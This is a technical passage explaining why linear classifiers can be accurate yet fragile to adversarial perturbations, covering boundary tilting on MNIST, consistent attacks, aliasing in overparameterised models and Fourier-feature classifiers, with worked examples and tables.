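They then trained soft-margin support vector machines to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, with seven values of C from 0.00001 to 10. The deviation angle rose almost linearly with the logarithm of C, from 4° to 83°, which shortens the average distance to the boundary by a factor of eight. The test error was lowest at C = 0.01. From C = 0.1 upwards, the training error approached zero while the test error rose, so the extra tilt did not improve accuracy on new digits.

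The weights also changed in appearance, from the average 3 minus the average 7 under the strongest regularisation to noise under the weakest. To find which directions the weights tilted along, Tanay and Griffin sorted the 783 directions perpendicular to the line between the means by how much the training digits vary along them. For C between 0.0001 and 0.01, the weights tilted mostly along directions of high variance. For larger C, they tilted increasingly along directions of low variance, as the account predicts. They never tilted along directions in which the digits do not vary at all, because moving the weights along those directions changes none of the training scores.

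In 2018 they repeated the experiment for every pair of digits, with 3,000 images of each digit and 81 levels of regularisation. Weak regularisation gave the lowest training error, intermediate regularisation gave the lowest test error, and strong regularisation gave the largest average distance to the boundary. How far the boundary tilted depended on how hard the two digits were to separate, and 7s and 9s were much harder to separate than 0s and 1s.

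Two further results count against the idea that a well-chosen C prevents strong adversarial examples. Both involve rescaling the data before training, as practitioners often do. When Tanay and Griffin scaled each pixel by its own variation and chose C for the best performance, the test error was only 1.2%, but the deviation angle in the original pixel space was 86°. With whitening, which rescales the data to have the same variance in every direction, the test error was 1.5% and the angle was within half a degree of 90°.

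| Images | Training | Error | Deviation angle | cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-random, 5% corrupted | Soft margin | 2.2% (training) | 3° | 0.999 |
| Half-random, 5% corrupted | Hard margin | 0% (training) | 87° | 0.05 |
| 3s and 7s | Strongest regularisation | above the minimum (test) | 4° | 0.997 |
| 3s and 7s | Weakest regularisation | above the minimum (test) | 83° | 0.13 |
| 3s and 7s, each pixel rescaled | C chosen for performance | 1.2% (test) | 86° | 0.08 |
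| 3s and 7s, whitened | C chosen for performance | 1.5% (test) | 90° | about 0 |

Rescaling magnifies the directions in which the digits hardly vary, so a penalty on the size of the rescaled weights does little to discourage large weights on those directions in the original pixels. The whitened case is extreme because rounding errors had left traces of variance in directions that should have had none. Changes of about 10⁻¹⁸, whether random or deliberate, could alter a label. The rescaled classifiers are the clearest evidence that a large tilt need not reduce accuracy.

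### Large training margins, small test margins

The hard-margin machine is fragile even though it maximizes the margin on the training points. One reason is that the margin is only the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point. In the example with the two odd points, training increased that smallest distance but reduced the average distance.

When features far outnumber examples, the training margin can overstate how far new examples are from the boundary, even without outliers. Suppose the first feature equals the class, +1 or −1, and d further features are pure noise, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. With 100 training examples and a very large d, the noise parts of the examples are long vectors, nearly perpendicular to one another. Adding a little of each example's noise, multiplied by its label, to the weight vector moves every training score in the right direction.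 A new example's noise is nearly perpendicular to the training noise, so its score barely changes. But the extra weights make the weight vector longer, which brings the boundary closer to the new example.

Let q = 0.05² × d/100, the squared length of the average of the 100 noise vectors after each is multiplied by its label. The maximum-margin weights are approximately proportional to 1 on the true feature and to that average on the noise features. The noise features then raise the training margin to about √(1 + q) and reduce the typical distance for a new point by the same factor, to about 1/√(1 + q).

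| Noise features | Angle from the true feature | Training margin | Typical distance for a new point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 27° | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 1,000,000 | 79° | 5.1 | 0.20 |

The classifier in the last row still gets almost every new point right. Distances for new points vary around 0.20 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the classifier errs only when a distance falls at least four standard deviations below the mean, which happens about three times in 100,000. But a perturbation one-fifth as long as the true feature requires will usually flip the label.

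The example also shows a limitation of the deviation angle as Tanay and Griffin measure it. The maximum-margin weights here point along the line between the means of the training examples, so their angle is zero. But 100 examples give a poor estimate of the true means in a million dimensions. For new points, the relevant angle is between the learned weights and the direction that truly separates the classes. This estimation error matters much less on MNIST, which has thousands of images of each digit and only 784 pixels per image.

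Statisticians knew a version of this problem as data piling, which Tanay and Griffin credit as the original inspiration for their account. Carmichael and Marron explain that once there are at least n − 1 features for n training points, some directions project all the training points in each class onto a single spot. The maximal data piling direction puts the two spots as far apart as possible, but new points do not land on them. In high dimensions, the hard-margin support vector machine behaves like this direction or a trimmed version of it. According to *Optimal Test-Data Piling in HDLSS Classification with Covariance Heterogeneity* (2022), statisticians have not considered the maximal data piling direction a suitable classifier, because it depends too much on the training data and generalises poorly.

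Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, found the same conflict between smallest and average margins when no labels were wrong. They trained logistic regression on 1,000 attacked examples with 8,000 features, only one of which determined the label. As they weakened the penalty on large weights, the smallest training margin and the robust error on new points both rose, while the average training margin fell. Under the true weights, the average margin was large but the smallest was small, so maximising the smallest margin moves a classifier away from those weights. They conjecture that because training points in high dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, a classifier has to spread weight over many irrelevant features to keep them all far from the boundary.

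Outliers can make this worse. In *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings*, Nakayama (2026) adds m outliers to one class and lets the dimension grow while the number of examples stays fixed. Let D be the outliers' typical squared distance from the midpoint between the class means, including their own noise, and let Δ be the squared distance between those means. If the outliers' displacements are nearly perpendicular to one another and to the line between the means, that class's ordinary points have no influence on the limiting classifier once m exceeds 4D/Δ, however many ordinary points there are.

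In Nakayama's analysis, outliers that affect both classes equally leave the limiting scores of new points unchanged but increase the length of the weight vector. The new points therefore keep their labels but lie closer to the boundary.

### Attacks that leave the true class alone

An attack is consistent if it leaves the true score unchanged, which neither a short distance to the boundary nor a large deviation angle guarantees. Vilucchio and colleagues work out exactly when a consistent attack exists, assuming that the true class depends on a linear score w⋆·x computed from the same features that the classifier sees. Donhauser and colleagues had already restricted attacks to consistent ones when they measured robust error.

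A perturbation δ changes the true score by w⋆·δ, so it is consistent exactly when it is perpendicular to the true weights w⋆. Now split the learned weights w into a part along w⋆ and a remainder, w⊥, perpendicular to it. The part along w⋆ contributes nothing to w·δ, so

w·δ = w⊥·δ ≤ ‖w⊥‖ ‖δ‖.

The two sides are equal when δ points along w⊥. The attacker is free to choose that direction, because w⊥ is itself perpendicular to w⋆. To reach the boundary, the change in score has to cancel w·x, so an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε has a consistent attack exactly when

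ε ‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|.

If θ is now the angle between w and w⋆, then ‖w⊥‖ = ‖w‖ sin θ, so the size of the smallest consistent attack is the ordinary distance to the boundary divided by sin θ.

For the weights (3, 4) and the point (2, 1), the ordinary ℓ2 distance to the boundary is 2. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1), which differ in direction by only 8°. The consistent distance, which counts only perturbations that keep the true score fixed, is then 14.1. That attack moves the point to (12, −9), where the true score is still 3. A perturbation of length 2 can reach the boundary only by also changing the true score. With the tilted weights (1, 10), the true weights (1, 0) and the point (1, 0), the distance rises only from 0.0995 to 0.1, because the shortest perturbation already leaves the true score almost unchanged.

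Adding a multiple of w⋆ to w does not change w·δ for any consistent δ. For other norms, the attacker's power is therefore the smallest dual norm of w − νw⋆ over all numbers ν, which replaces ‖w⊥‖ in the condition. For an ℓ∞ attack on the point (2, 1), any ν from 3 to 4 gives the minimum ℓ1 norm of 1, so each coordinate has to change by 10, compared with 1.43 for an unrestricted attack.

(The definition is strict. A perturbation that alters the true score without changing its sign also preserves the true label, but it does not count as consistent. The condition therefore understates how many label-preserving attacks exist.)

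### How likely a consistent attack is

If the inputs are normally distributed with mean 0 and covariance matrix Σ, the score w·x is normal with variance wᵀΣw. The probability that a random input has a consistent ℓ2 attack within a budget of ε is the probability that |w·x| is at most ε‖w⊥‖:

2Φ(ε‖w⊥‖ / √(wᵀΣw)) − 1,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. Vilucchio and colleagues mostly study inputs whose d coordinates are independent with variance 1/d, so that a typical input has length 1 in any dimension. The formula then simplifies to 2Φ(ε√d sin θ) − 1. A budget of ε = 0.1, a tenth of the length of the input, gives these probabilities.

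| Angle between learned and true weights | d = 100 | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 61% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
| 5.7° | 8% | 68% | practically 100% |
| 0.57° | 0.8% | 8% | 68% |
| 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As d grows, an input of length 1 spreads over more directions and its component along any one of them gets smaller, so a typical score shrinks like ‖w‖/√d. The largest change an attacker can make to the score, ε‖w‖ sin θ, does not shrink. The probability that a consistent attack exists therefore tends to one at any fixed angle other than 0° or 180°. With perfect alignment, sin θ is zero, so no consistent attack exists in any dimension.

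The result is about perturbations whose size is a fixed fraction of the input's length. If every coordinate had variance 1, a typical input would have length √d, and the probability for a fixed ε and angle would not depend on d.

Vilucchio and colleagues also calculated the errors of classifiers trained in the ordinary way, with a weak penalty on large weights and as many examples as features. Under their scaling, an ℓ2 budget of about 1/√d flips half the labels. With 500 features, that is 4.5% of the input's length, and simulations of that size agreed with the theory. The simplified formula gives similar values. Half the inputs have a consistent attack once ε reaches 0.95/√d at an angle of 45°, or 0.67/√d at 90°.

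When inputs vary equally in every direction, however, a classifier tilted 45° from the true rule is inaccurate. By the tilt formula, it disagrees with the true rule on a share θ/π of inputs, which is 25% at that angle. At a 1% error rate, the angle is only 1.8°, and the attacker needs a perturbation of about 21/√d times the input's length to flip half the labels consistently. With a million features, that is still small, about 2% of the input's length, but it is 32 times what an unrestricted attacker needs.

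A classifier can be much easier to fool, without being less accurate, when the data has low variance in some direction. For example, two classifiers can each have a 0.2% error rate on two-feature data with a variance of 1 along the true weights. If the variance in the other direction is also 1, the angle between the learned and true weights is 0.36°, and half the inputs have a consistent attack only when the perturbation budget reaches 107. If the variance in the other direction is a million times smaller, the angle can be 81°, and a budget of 0.11, about a thousand times smaller, is enough.

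Vilucchio and colleagues tested how variance affects vulnerability, using inputs whose variance fell off across directions as a power law. They fixed the angle between the learned and true weights at 60° and varied which directions contained the misaligned part of the learned weights. The classifier was more vulnerable when that part lay in the directions of lowest variance than when it lay in the ten directions of highest variance after the true one. Boundary tilting, in which a classifier can be badly misaligned and still accurate, is thus a special case of their condition.

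### Where the misalignment comes from

Vilucchio and colleagues divide the misalignment into two parts. The algorithmic part is the gap between a particular training method and the best possible one, given the same data. Better training can reduce it. The statistical part is what remains even with the best possible method, because a limited number of examples does not determine the true weights. (Adding features has mixed effects in their analysis, raising some measures of error and lowering others.)

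Much of the tilt in the corrupted-image experiment came from the training algorithm, since regularisation alone reduced the angle from 87° to 3° on the same problem. In the example with a million noise features, a softer margin would not have helped, because the weights already pointed along the line between the training means.

The statistical part shrinks as data accumulate. Vilucchio and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the error of the best possible method falls in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of examples, but never reaches zero at a fixed ratio. On data that vary equally in every direction, the angle is proportional to the error, so with ten times as many examples per feature, an attacker would need perturbations about ten times as long. Because the error never reaches zero, they call consistent attacks irreducible, though the term applies only if the true weights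 can take any value in a continuous range. If the true weights are sparse or come from a discrete set, the best method can sometimes recover them exactly once n/d passes a threshold, and then no consistent attack remains.

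## How does the signal-processing account explain a correct but fragile classifier?

When training examples are too few to determine the true weights, other weights fit them just as well. Engineers face the same problem when they record a continuous signal as separate readings, because different signals can produce identical readings. The signal-processing account applies their analysis of this problem to linear classifiers.

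### Two waves with the same readings

A sine wave with one cycle per second has height sin(2πt) at time t. Suppose an instrument measures it ten times a second, at t = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. A wave with 11 cycles per second produces the same readings, because from one reading to the next the slow wave goes through 0.1 of a cycle and the fast one through 1.1, and the extra whole cycle brings the fast wave back to the same height. The two waves differ between readings. At t = 0.25, for example, the slow wave is at 1 and the fast one is at −1.

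Each wave is an alias of the other. Waves with 21, 31 and 41 cycles per second are aliases too, and it is impossible to tell from the readings which of these waves the instrument recorded. A spinning fan can look motionless under a flashing light for the same reason, if its blades make a whole number of turns between flashes.

The solution, from the sampling theorem, is to take readings at more than twice the highest frequency in the signal. Ruling out the wave with 11 cycles per second would take more than 22 readings per second. Undersampling means taking too few readings for the range of frequencies that might be present.

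### From readings to training examples

Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019) applied this to linear models in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*. A training example corresponds to a reading, and a feature to a wave that might be present. The number of examples, n, corresponds to the sampling rate, and the number of features, d, to the range of frequencies. An overparameterised model, with d greater than n, therefore corresponds to an undersampled signal, and many functions fit its training labels.

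The minimum-norm interpolator mixes these functions. Suppose the only features are the waves with 1 and 11 cycles per second, and the training data are ten readings of the slow one. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 fits the data, including (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pair with the smallest norm is (0.5, 0.5), so the signal "bleeds" into its alias, in the 2019 paper's phrase. This function is right at every reading, but at t = 0.25 it gives 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, where the true wave is at 1. With m aliases, the true wave would keep only 1/(m + 1) of the weight.

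Exact aliases like these depend on evenly spaced readings. If the features vary independently, no single feature will match the true one at every training point. But when there are at least n other features, some weighted combination of them will almost certainly match it and act as an alias.

Spreading also reduces the effect of noise, which is why the paper's title includes the word "harmless". Suppose each reading contains a random error with variance σ², which an interpolator has to fit along with the signal. With n equally weighted waves, the predictions between readings have an error of the same variance. With d waves, the interpolator divides each error among d/n aliases, which largely cancel between readings, and the variance falls to σ²n/d. With a hundred times as many waves as readings, the variance is 1% of σ².

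The same arithmetic applies to signal and noise. Muthukumar and colleagues simulated 5,000 measurements of a signal that depended on 500 features, then added more and more irrelevant features, all independent and with equal variance. As they did, the error on new points approached that of a model that always predicts zero. On average, a fraction n/d of the signal remains in such a model, where n is the number of measurements and d is the number of features. With 30,000 features, that fraction is one-sixth.

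### Making the true feature larger

More of the signal remains if the true feature is larger than its aliases. When a feature is 10 times larger, a tenth of the weight has the same effect on the score, so using that feature adds less to the length of the weight vector.

Let W be the variance of the true feature, and let each of its m aliases have variance 1. At the training points, suppose the true feature supplies a fraction a of the score and each alias supplies a fraction b, so that a + mb = 1. The squared length of the weight vector is a²/W + mb², and it is smallest when

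a = W/(W + m) and b = 1/(W + m).

At the training points, the aliases all match the true feature and together contribute m/(W + m) of the score. At other points, their values differ and partly cancel, so their total is typically only √m/(W + m).

With W = 50 and m = 100, the true feature supplies a third of each training score and the aliases supply two-thirds. At a new point, the true feature still contributes about 0.33, while the aliases typically contribute 0.067, which can be positive or negative. The score therefore usually has the right sign, even though two-thirds of the signal is lost.

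Someone has to choose the scale of the features before training, so the true feature's advantage cannot come from the training data, but the advantage need not be deliberate. In another simulation, Muthukumar and colleagues took ten noisy measurements of a quantity that always equalled 1. Every feature was also 1 plus a little independent noise, so the average of the features approximated the constant well. Once features outnumbered measurements, adding more features reduced the error, because a constant that every feature contains has a large advantage.

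### Survival and contamination

Survival, S, is the trained model's weight on the true feature divided by the true rule's weight on it. Contamination, C, is the standard deviation, over new points, of the other features' total contribution to the score. In the calculation with m aliases, S = W/(W + m) and C = √m/(W + m).

In their 2021 paper, Muthukumar and colleagues used these two quantities to compare classification with regression, which means predicting a number rather than a class. They assumed that a single feature determines the true value, and scaled that value to have variance 1. For independent features with mean 0, the average squared error of the predicted number is

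(1 − S)² + C².

The error is small only if S is close to 1 and C is close to 0. A model with S = 0.1 and C = 0.001 has an error of 0.81, almost as bad as always predicting zero, which has an error of 1.

Classification uses only the sign of the score. Multiplying all the weights by ten would raise S to 1 in that model without changing a single label, so the size of S cannot matter by itself. If the features are normally distributed, the share of new points that the model misclassifies is

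½ − (1/π) arctan(S/C).

Let U be the true value and C·V the contamination, where U and V are independent standard normal variables. The score is SU + CV, and its sign differs from the sign of U exactly when V/U is less than −S/C. Because V/U follows the Cauchy distribution, this happens with probability (1/π) arctan(C/S). For the model with S = 0.1 and C = 0.001, S/C is 100 and the classification error is 0.3%.

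Part of this error comes from points whose true value is close to 0, where slight contamination can change the sign. If the true value is always +1 or −1, there are no such points. With normally distributed contamination, the error is then the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −S/C. When S/C is 3.16, this error is 0.08%, compared with 9.7% from the arctangent formula.

Training a classifier usually means fitting labels of ±1 rather than the true values. Muthukumar and colleagues show that when the true value is normally distributed and there are many examples, this multiplies survival by √(2/π), or about 0.80. If a share ν of the labels is wrong, survival is multiplied by a further factor of 1 − 2ν, so having 10% of the labels wrong reduces it by another fifth. Constant factors like these don't change whether S/C grows or shrinks as the training set grows.

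### Bi-level weighting and its three regimes

Whether survival or contamination dominates depends on how much larger the true feature is than the others. Bi-level weighting controls this difference with a parameter q. There are n training examples and d = n^p features, with p greater than 1 and q between 0 and p. The true feature has variance n^(p−q), and the others all have the same variance, about 1. At q = p, the true feature is no larger than the rest, and its advantage grows as q falls.

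Each feature has about d/n = n^(p−1) aliases, which gives m = n^(p−1) and W = n^(p−q). Survival is close to 1 when W is much larger than m, which happens when q < 1. The ratio of survival to contamination is W/√m = n^((p+1)/2 − q), so it grows with n as long as q < (p+1)/2.

This count applies to features with exact aliases, but Muthukumar and colleagues proved that independent Gaussian features have the same thresholds. As n grows, the minimum-norm interpolator behaves as follows.

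| Range of q | Regression error | Classification error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 | Both work |
| Between 1 and (p + 1)/2 | Tends to 1 | Tends to 0 | Only classification works |
| Between (p + 1)/2 and p | Tends to 1 | Tends to 50% | Both fail |

In the middle range, survival tends to zero, but contamination tends to zero faster. A larger p widens this range, from between 1 and 1.5 at p = 2 to between 1 and 2 at p = 3. Extra features help here because the lost signal is divided into more parts, which cancel more thoroughly at new points. (This holds with q fixed, which means that the true feature's variance also rises as p does.)

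The theorem also covers models with several large features. If there are n^r of them and the true feature is one of them, both thresholds fall by r. The theorem still applies if the true rule combines several large features, because rotating the coordinates turns the combination into a single feature without changing the minimum-norm solution. A true feature among the small ones would not have this advantage.

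Muthukumar and colleagues checked the regimes by simulation with 529 examples and 12,167 features, 23 of them large. They varied q and trained both a minimum-norm interpolator and a hard-margin support vector machine, which had very similar classification errors. When q was above about 0.7, every training point was a support vector, so the two classifiers were identical. Their theorem guarantees this only under much stricter conditions than these simulations met.

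### Two classes and 10,000 features

The following calculation, which keeps only the largest terms, applies bi-level weighting to two separate classes. It uses n = 100, p = 2 and q = 1.25, in the middle of the range where only classification works. This gives 10,000 features. One is strong, with variance 100^0.75 = 31.6, and equals 5.6 in one class and −5.6 in the other. The other 9,999 are independent normal noise with variance 1, unrelated to the class.

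The strong feature can fit every label by itself. It needs a weight of 1/5.6, or 0.18, which has a squared length of 0.032.

The noise can also fit every label, as in the earlier example with a million noise features. Here each training example's noise has a squared length of about 10,000, so the weights are the sum of the 100 noise vectors, each multiplied by its label and divided by 10,000. The squared length of these weights is about 100 × 10,000/10,000² = 0.01. Fitting the labels with noise alone therefore takes a shorter weight vector than using the one feature that determines the class.

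The minimum-norm interpolator combines the two. If the strong feature supplies a fraction a of each training score and the noise supplies the rest, the squared length of the weights is

0.032a² + 0.01(1 − a)².

This is smallest at a = 0.24, so survival is 0.24, and noise supplies the other 0.76 of each training score. A new example contains noise that the noise weights were not fitted to. Their contribution to its score has a standard deviation of √0.01 = 0.1 before scaling by 0.76, so the contamination is 0.076.

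A new example from the positive class therefore has a score of about 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.076. The classifier gets it wrong only if the noise contributes less than −0.24, which is 3.16 standard deviations below its mean and has a probability of 0.08%. (Treating the noise exactly changes the survival to 0.242 and the error rate to 0.07%.) The score is still a poor estimate of the label's numerical value, +1 or −1, with an average squared error of 0.58.

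The same calculation for other values of q, still with 100 examples and 10,000 features, gives a result in each of the three regimes.

| q | Variance of the strong feature | Survival | Contamination | Average squared error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.009 | 0.008 | practically 0 |
| 1.25 | 31.6 | 0.24 | 0.076 | 0.58 | 0.08% |
| 1.75 | 3.2 | 0.03 | 0.097 | 0.95 | 38% |

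At the threshold q = 1, fitting the labels with the true feature requires a weight vector of the same length as fitting them with noise. Above this threshold, noise supplies more than half of every training score.

A larger training set reduces the test error at q = 1.25 but does not restore the signal. With 10,000 examples, and so 100 million features, survival falls to 0.09 and contamination to 0.009. The ratio of survival to contamination rises from 3.16 to 10, so errors on new examples become extremely rare. But the average squared error rises to 0.83 because the classifier's scores at new points shrink towards zero.

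A maximum-margin classifier would do no better. Every training point is a support vector here, so the maximum-margin classifier has the same weights as the interpolator.

### Why training results hide the loss

All the training scores in the example have size 1, whether survival is 0.91 or 0.03, so someone who looked only at the training data would see a perfect fit in every case.

The training margin is also a poor guide to test error. With 32 examples, Muthukumar and colleagues increased the number of features in two kinds of model and measured the margin in feature space. In one model, the features were independent and had equal variance, so the true feature had no advantage. In the other, each feature was a noisy copy of the same underlying number, whose sign determined the label. The training margin grew in both models because more features allowed shorter weight vectors to fit the labels,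 but test error rose in the first and fell in the second. A standard margin-based upper bound on test error was above 100% throughout, and therefore uninformative.

Test error is more informative than training error, but it depends only on the ratio of survival to contamination. A classifier that has kept nearly all of the signal therefore has the same test error as one that has lost most of it, if their ratios are equal.

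### From contamination to attacks

Contamination measures the average effect of the spurious features. It stays small because their contributions cancel at ordinary points, but an attacker can undo the cancellation. In the two-class example, noise adds 0.76 to the score of every positive training example because the weights were built from that noise. It adds about zero to the score of a new positive example. To get the new example misclassified, an attacker has to make the noise features contribute −0.24, which is less than a third the size of their contribution in training. A change about 3% as long as the example's existing noise is enough to do this.

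The classifier is correct on ordinary examples because their noise is almost unrelated to the noise in the training examples. It is fragile because an attacker can add noise that is closely related to the training noise. This attack is consistent because it leaves the strong feature, and therefore the true class, unchanged.

Muthukumar and colleagues noted in a 2019 footnote that spreading noise over aliases helps in the average case but that the worst case may be very different, and they connected this gap with adversarial examples in neural networks. Neither that paper nor the 2021 one calculates robust error, so the three regimes describe only performance on ordinary data.

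The attacker in the two-class example must also be able to adjust 9,999 noise features separately, the kind of power that Narang and colleagues consider unrealistic. They propose that a poorly fitted function could cause adversarial examples even when the attacker controls only a low-dimensional input.

The independent-feature model cannot be used to test that proposal, because an attacker who changes the input to a feature map cannot change each feature separately. The proofs for independent features don't cover such cases either. Muthukumar and colleagues exclude kernel methods, which use feature maps, because the features can depend on one another in complicated ways. Low survival leaves a classifier with small scores at new points, but whether an attacker can exploit them depends on how the features change with the input.

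## Can a classifier be fragile when its input is a single number?

Narang and colleagues study a classifier whose input is one number between −1 and 1, which the attacker can only raise or lower. The classifier still becomes easy to fool. Because the input has only one dimension, researchers can write down the learned function and find every point it misclassifies.

### A constant and its aliases

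The n training inputs are evenly spaced, 2/n apart. They all have the label +1, and so does every other input in the range. A constant label looks like a strange thing to learn, but the choice is deliberate. It only makes sense to ask for a robust classifier if the true label does not itself change when the input moves slightly, and a constant label never changes. Every successful attack in this model is therefore consistent. (The theory also covers labels that alternate in regular blocks, following the sign of sin(2πkx) for a whole number k below n, once the feature weights are adjusted to match.)

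The feature map turns the input x into d Fourier features, which are the constant 1/√2 and the pairs sin(kπx) and cos(kπx) for k = 1, ..., (d − 1)/2. Under bi-level weighting, d is about n^p, the constant feature is multiplied by √W with W = n^(p−q), and the other features keep a weight of about 1.

With n = 100, p = 2 and q = 1.5, W is 10 and there are 10,001 features: the constant, 5,000 sines and 5,000 cosines. The training inputs are 0.02 apart. cos(100πx) completes one cycle between neighboring training inputs and equals 1 at each of them. So do cos(200πx), cos(300πx) and so on up to cos(5,000πx), which complete a whole number of cycles over the same distance. These 50 cosines are the aliases of the constant. Every other wave either adds up to zero over the training inputs or is zero at each of them. Giving such a wave any weight would lengthen the weight vector without helping to produce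 the same score at every training input, so the minimum-norm interpolator gives it none.

What remains is a choice between the constant and its m aliases, where m = (d − 1)/2n. Let the constant contribute s to each training score and let each alias contribute b. Fitting the labels requires

s + mb = 1.

The shortest weight vector follows from the earlier calculation for a true feature with m aliases. The squared value of the constant feature is W/2 after weighting, so W/2 takes the place of W, which gives

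s = W/(W + 2m) and b = 2/(W + 2m).

Since 2m is about n^(p−1), s is about 1/(1 + n^(q−1)). This is the survival of the true signal. (The coefficients printed in the main lemma of Narang and colleagues do not add up to a training score of 1, although those in their appendix do.)

In the example, s is 10/110, or 0.091, and the 50 aliases supply the other 0.909 of every training score. The constant function alone would have fitted all the labels, and no perturbation could have changed its output. But the preference for short weights ruled it out, because it needs a weight vector of length 0.45, while the mixture's has length 0.13.

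### Dips beside every training point

The learned function is

f(x) = s + (1 − s)·A(x),

where A(x) is the average of the m aliases:

A(x) = [cos(nπx) + cos(2nπx) + … + cos(mnπx)]/m.

There is a closed form for this average. Write θ for nπx and multiply the sum of the cosines by 2 sin(θ/2). Each term becomes a difference between two sines, sin((j + ½)θ) − sin((j − ½)θ), and all but the first and last sines cancel. This leaves

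A(x) = [sin((m + ½)θ)/sin(θ/2) − 1]/(2m).

The ratio of sines is the Dirichlet kernel, a standard function in Fourier analysis. It has a tall spike at each training input, with ripples on both sides that shrink with distance.

At a training input, every cosine equals 1, so their average is also 1. A short distance away, the fast cosines have moved further through their cycles than the slow ones. In the example, at a distance of 0.00028, the slowest alias has hardly moved and the fastest is about 255° into its cycle, with the others spread evenly between them. A cosine is negative from 90° to 270°, so nearly two-thirds of the aliases are negative, and the average of all the aliases is −0.23. Further out, the cosines are spread over many full cycles and mostly cancel.

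Adding aliases makes this dip narrower but hardly changes its depth, which approaches 22% of the height of the spike. Narang and colleagues relate this to Gibbs' phenomenon. When a finite number of waves approximates a function with a sudden jump, the approximation overshoots next to the jump by about 9% of the jump's height, and using more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. Here the aliases combine to form a narrow spike at each training input, and the dips are the overshoot on either side. (The researchers also mention Runge's phenomenon, the wild swings that a high-degree polynomial can make between evenly spaced points that it fits exactly.)

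The surviving constant lifts the whole curve by s. The learned score therefore falls below zero beside each training input if

s < 0.22(1 − s),

which means that s has to be below about 0.18. Narang and colleagues round this critical value to one-sixth. Above it, the score is positive for every input, so the classifier makes no mistakes and no attack can succeed. Below it, there are misclassified inputs on both sides of every training input.

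### An example with 100 training inputs

The example's survival is 0.091, well below the critical value. The score is 1 at each training input but reaches zero only 0.00022 away, about a ninetieth of the gap between training inputs. It falls to −0.12 and becomes positive again at a distance of 0.00036. At around 0.0007, it drops slightly below zero again. Over the rest of the gap, it oscillates around 0.08, which has the right sign but is far from the true value of 1.

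The classifier gets 1.7% of inputs wrong, a share found by adding up the widths of the dips. The average squared error is 0.83, so the same function would be almost useless for predicting the number 1.

Every input is within 0.01 of a training input, and even the points halfway between training inputs are slightly less than 0.01 from the nearest dip. An attacker who can move the input by 0.0093, less than half a per cent of its range, can therefore fool the classifier at every input. The robust error falls to 57% if the attacker can move the input by only 0.005, and to 17% at 0.001.

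Changing q while keeping 100 examples and about 10,000 features gives the following results. The last column uses the same survival and contamination values but assumes independent features, whose contributions are normally distributed at a new point.

| q | Survival | Lowest score | Test error | Robust error at 0.01 | Test error, independent features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | practically 0 |
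| 1.25 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | 0.08% |
| 1.5 | 0.091 | −0.12 | 1.7% | 100% | 16% |
| 1.75 | 0.031 | −0.19 | 9% | 100% | 38% |

Robustness does not decline gradually between the second and third rows. At q = 1.25, the classifier has lost three-quarters of the signal but is still perfectly robust, because the dips stop just above zero.

### Why the classifier is still accurate

At q = 1.5, survival and contamination are both 0.091. With independent features, a classifier like this misclassifies about one new input in six. The Fourier classifier misclassifies one in sixty, and the difference comes from where the contamination falls.

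With independent features, the spurious contribution to the score is about equally likely to be large at any new point. With Fourier features, nearly nine-tenths of its total squared size lies in the spikes, which take up 2% of the interval. Most of the spike is also harmless because it pushes the score up, towards the correct label. Outside the spikes, the spurious contribution is much smaller than its standard deviation suggests, so even a weak surviving signal outweighs it. Narang and colleagues call this pattern, in which the learned function is far more sensitive near the training inputs than elsewhere, spatial localisation.

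Localisation also settled a question left open by earlier work. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Muthukumar and colleagues analysed evenly spaced inputs and Fourier features, with cos(x) as the true function. They bounded the test error with Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only a quantity's standard deviation to limit how often it can be far from its mean. This showed that classification works for q below (p + 1)/2, as it does with independent features. They could not tell whether it fails above that threshold, because the inequality doesn't depend on where the large values occur. Narang and colleagues located the points where the score crosses zero, which let them show that, for the constant target, classification works up to q = p.

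Their results for a growing training set are as follows. The robust error is for a perturbation of 1/n.

| Range of q | Average squared error | Test error, Fourier features | Test error, independent features | Robust error, Fourier features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 |
| Between 1 and (p + 1)/2 | Tends to 1 | Tends to 0 | Tends to 0 | Tends to 100% |
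| Between (p + 1)/2 and p | Tends to 1 | Tends to 0 | Tends to 50% | Tends to 100% |

Robustness fails at the same threshold as regression, q = 1. Above it, survival tends to zero as the training set grows, while the depth of the dips stays near 22% of the spike, so the score eventually falls below zero. The test error depends instead on how much of the interval the dips cover. The ripples shrink in inverse proportion to the distance from the training input, so only the dips close to it can exceed the weak surviving signal and cause errors. The share of the interval where this can happen is roughly proportional to n^(q−p), which tends to zero whenever q is below p.

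With p = 2 and q = 1.5, increasing the number of training inputs from 100 to 10,000 reduces the test error from 1.7% to 0.2%. The perturbation size needed to fool the classifier at every input also shrinks, from about 0.01 to about 0.0001. With independent features, the test error would stay at 16%, because survival and contamination would fall together.

This result depends on the function having steep places beside every training input, so that the attacker always has one within reach. Narang and colleagues point out that a function that is very steep in just one place can give the attacker only one adversarial example.

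### How many examples it takes

The robust error tends to 100%, but it can take many training examples to get there. It jumps from 0 to 100% when survival falls below the critical value, and survival falls very slowly when q is only slightly above 1. Narang and colleagues give about 5.55^(1/(q−1)) as a sufficient number of examples. Using the critical value directly gives somewhat smaller numbers. With p = 2, fewer than ten training inputs are enough at q = 1.5, but it takes about 430 at q = 1.25 and more than four million at q = 1.1.

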